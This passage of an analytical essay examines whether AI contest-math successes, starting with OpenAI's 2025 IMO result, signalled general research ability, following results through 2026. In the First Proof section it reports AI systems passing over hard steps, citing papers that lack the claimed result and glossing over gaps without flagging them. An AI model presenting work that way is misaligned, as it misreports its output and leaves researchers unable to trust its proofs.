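Brown later wrote that the team had collected, curated and trained on high-quality mathematical data over several months. This partly answers Marcus's question about whether the training data was raw or preprocessed. It is consistent with Brown's claim that the model was not IMO-specific, because a general method still needs data to learn from, and mathematical data needn't be IMO data. But it gives Marcus some support, because it means the score couldn't show how the model would do in a subject for which nobody had prepared such data.

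Programming contests gave better evidence of a general ability. In August 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, which would have placed it sixth among the human contestants. According to Brown, the system drew answers from several models, and the unmodified IMO model did best. In September OpenAI's systems solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a university contest in which the best human team solved 11. GPT-5 solved all but the hardest problem, which an experimental model solved.

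The August programming result is more useful for judging the July claim because it involved the same model. It shows that the model's skill was not confined to mathematics, though outsiders again had to rely on OpenAI's account of which model had done the work. But programming is closely related to mathematics, and a computer can test whether a program gives the right output, so success there is little evidence of skill in law, medicine or history.

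### The odd style of OpenAI's proofs

Davis and Marcus doubted that OpenAI's system was a standard LLM because of how its proofs were written. Earlier LLMs, and DeepMind's new one, wrote smooth prose fit for a textbook, while OpenAI's model wrote like a mathematician muttering through an unrehearsed talk. If the system was not a standard LLM, people could no longer expect it to work across many fields just because ordinary LLMs do.

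In a typical passage from the proof for problem 3, the model has to show that an odd prime r cannot divide rⁿ − 1. A textbook author might write that rⁿ is a multiple of r, so rⁿ − 1 is one less than a multiple of r, and r cannot divide it. The model wrote, "r^n divisible by r, difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot."

Greg Burnham, who quoted this passage in his analysis for Epoch AI, thought it looked more like a chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. He didn't know the reason for the style but suspected it was "not too significant", because the logic was the same as a human would use. Mowshowitz passed on a blunter explanation from the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who thought OpenAI had put the model through an extreme amount of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz also complained that people were grading a talking horse's grammar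 when the news was that the horse could talk, a reply to Tao's objections about test conditions that applies even better to the argument from style.

Brundage's explanation is plausible. Training that rewards only correct proofs does nothing to preserve good writing. An ordinary LLM could therefore end up with this style, so the style is poor evidence of an unusual design. But heavy training on proofs could also have made the model worse at other things, one of the possibilities Davis and Marcus asked about. The style therefore doesn't show whether the model's ability is general. Neither does the score, since Huang and Yang got the same one from an ordinary public LLM.

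### What the problems could reveal

Burnham mainly argued that the 2025 paper was a poor test. He used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". Problem 1 was rated 5, problems 4 and 5 were rated 15, problem 2 was rated 20, problem 3 was rated 25 and problem 6 was rated 50. An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Only one other paper since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or below.

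A moderate advance would have shown up on problems rated between 25 and 50, but the exam had none. Google had already announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the USA Math Olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. A model slightly better than its predecessors and one that was much better could therefore both have scored exactly 35. Burnham concluded only that the exam gave the new models little chance to show new abilities, not that they had none.

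Burnham did find a hint that the models' abilities were uneven. Problem 1 concerns lines that cover a triangular arrangement of points. The key is to notice that, above a certain size, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Chen's solution makes this step in a sentence, but both companies' models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham attributed this to weak spatial intuition, which the models overcame by working longer.

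Problem 6 is weak evidence against the models, since almost all the students failed to solve it too. Burnham wrote that no LLM had even found the right final answer, which is easier than proving it. Wei's remark that OpenAI's model "knew" it had failed is more interesting. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had asked whether the models submitted wrong answers, because he thought this mattered for their future usefulness in mathematics. A researcher can work with an assistant that reports when it has failed, but can lose days to a long proof with a hidden error. Burnham found Wei's statement plausible because LLMs are fairly good at judging contest proofs. Recognizing failure would also be a more general skill than any shown in the five solved problems, but a single problem is weak evidence that the model has it.

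### Would contest skill lead to research?

Davis and Marcus were mostly cautious about whether the scores showed a general ability. They wrote that many leading mathematicians did well in contests when they were young but many did not, and that the skills the IMO tests are far from the most important ones in research. They cited Kevin Buzzard, who had posted that success on IMO problems might not lead to direct progress in research.

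Litt made a similar case in a comment that Willison (2025) recorded on 21 July. He called the IMO result immensely impressive, then asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." The hypothesis is a famous problem about how prime numbers are distributed, unsolved since 1859. Litt noted that IMO contestants get an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed likely obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data, but said some or all of them might soon be solved.

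Davis and Marcus called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. They wrote that an AI system had only once autonomously proved a theorem of even middling importance, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. The conjecture was that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false.

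For some months, events seemed to support Marcus's caveats. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of those problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom didn't know about, and Weil deleted the post.

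### Schmidt's deadline

Schmidt made the forecast on the podcast Moonshots (2025), saying that AI-based "worldclass mathematicians" would likely emerge "in the next one year". Smith (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*, dates the episode to Thursday 17 July 2025, two days before OpenAI's announcement. The forecast's deadline was therefore 17 July 2026, or a few weeks earlier if the year is counted from the recording. Schmidt gave a one-year timeline again by December 2025, when The Harvard Crimson (2025) quoted him as saying that many people expected AI mathematicians "in the next year".

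In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* judged that some AI results matched discoveries in professional journals, but that none was a "world-beating breakthrough". It also reported that the IMO scores led mathematicians who had dismissed the models to try them, and that some found the models could help with new work. Davis and Marcus hadn't considered this link between contests and research.

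A bigger result came on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI again credited a general-purpose reasoning model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). This was already more than the "middling" theorem that Davis and Marcus had conceded AI might prove.

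The best controlled evidence from before the deadline is a June test by First Proof, a project run by mathematicians. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) collected ten problems that researchers had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They ran four AI systems themselves, gave each 24 hours with no human help, and had at least two experts referee every answer without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if it needed only minor corrections or none.

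Across all the systems, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. For individual systems, Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports four or five passing answers for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and six or seven for the best system, a scaffold around the same model. The referees admired one solution to a problem about random processes because it used a new route to a result that had taken its human authors four to five weeks. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks of part-time work.

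The failures also bear on Wei's claim about problem 6. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to spell out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. The rules called for ten solutions, so the systems couldn't leave a problem blank, but these proofs glossed over their gaps without flagging them.

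Nature reported that the models had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, which seems a fair judgment of Schmidt's forecast too. But the test understates what AI could do that summer, because the organisers chose problems that several recent models had failed to solve and excluded unreleased systems. Unreleased systems had done far better than public ones in an informal round in February, though those results were hard to judge because OpenAI acknowledged that people had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems.

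On 20 July 2026, three days after the deadline, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. The conjecture, whose history goes back to 1884, is that a polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Alpöge's map has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends both (1, 0, 2) and (0, 6, −142) to (2, 6, 0), so no map can undo it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quoted Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, who thought it was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had yet played a significant role.

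Schmidt's forecast was therefore wrong by its own deadline, but not by much. "World-class mathematician" is a loose phrase, and a generous judge might say that the unreleased models of May 2026 already qualified at their best, though they weren't reliable enough to qualify fully. Davis and Marcus were right to doubt the date, but they shouldn't have called the idea a fantasy.

### The results of autumn 2026

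OpenAI's release of 6 October consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems in the release, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for objects that break a rule. No human mathematician has ever solved 234 open problems at once, but the model fully solved only about 6% of the problems OpenAI had posed, counting those on which it made no progress.

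One of the papers presents a proof by OpenAI's model of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann proposed that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on the vertical line at ½. Mathematicians already knew that these points lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, but until October nobody had ruled out any part of it with a fixed width. The model proved that none lie to the right of ⅞ and, by symmetry, none lie to the left of ⅛, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

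First Proof published another round on 14 October, with solutions of up to twelve pages. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten problems right on its own and that ProofCouncil, the scaffold that had done best in June, got nine. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. In October a wrong proof could lose points while a blank answer scored zero, which rewarded the self-knowledge that Wei had described. An entry built on Claude Opus 5.5 declined five problems, got three right and submitted failed proofs for the other two.

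Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, sixteen months after Litt's comment. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Claude produced 17 million lines of Lean code. The article adds that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs the next day to confirm that every step was valid. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

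Litt had said only that such a proof was not *clearly* on the horizon, and few people expected it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. The obstacles on Litt's list held AI back for much less time than most people expected. Buzzard's view of AI also changed. After Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, he predicted that AI would formalise new research "on the fly", as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November.

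LLMs went from contest problems to major open ones in little more than a year, which makes contest skill look like a better sign of research ability than Davis and Marcus thought. This doesn't prove that the July 2025 method led to the later results. OpenAI has said that its research work builds on the IMO model, but it hasn't published enough for anyone else to trace the connection.

### What Marcus said in 2026

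Marcus continued to praise the results but question their breadth. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) called the May result on the Erdős conjecture "clearly impressive" and urged scepticism. Most of the post is an email from Cal Newport, a computer scientist, who argued that if OpenAI's model were generally brilliant, the company would be showing off work worth large sums to its customers. This argument is suggestive at best. A company might also choose to show off mathematics because nobody can dispute a correct proof.

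On 7 October, the day after OpenAI's mass release, Marcus repeated almost all of his 2025 complaints in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI hadn't explained its procedure or the model's architecture, training or failure rate, so "we have zero idea of how generalizable the result is outside math". In his view, the system might be a real step towards artificial general intelligence, or only a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever".

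Marcus was right about most of the omissions. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published prompts for only ten of the results, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts. But they could estimate the failure rate three days after Marcus's post. They also reported that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, though the Riemann paper did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more.

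Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published two days after it. But he stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and he doubted that current AI could have done it alone. He also noted how much the work depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus wrongly described the proof, which is Lean code, as 250,000 pages long. That was the length of an abandoned attempt at a readable version, as Romero (2026) explains in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

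Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 with brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used the same comparison in September to mean nearly the opposite. Scientific American reported that he called an AI result on the equations of fluid motion "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" and urged mathematicians to discuss where to go next. Marcus's comparison isn't quite fair to Claude, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and prose. Lean can't account for everything either, since the First Proof referees judged proofs written for people to read.

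Marcus's point about checking is much stronger, and Yudkowsky, who was far more alarmed by the proof, accepted a version of it. Yudkowsky expected the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He thought this would include AI research, so even an ability limited to testable work could have enormous consequences. Marcus thinks the limit leaves out most of what businesses and scientists need. The Riemann proof does not test Brown's claim about hard-to-verify tasks, because a computer could check every line.
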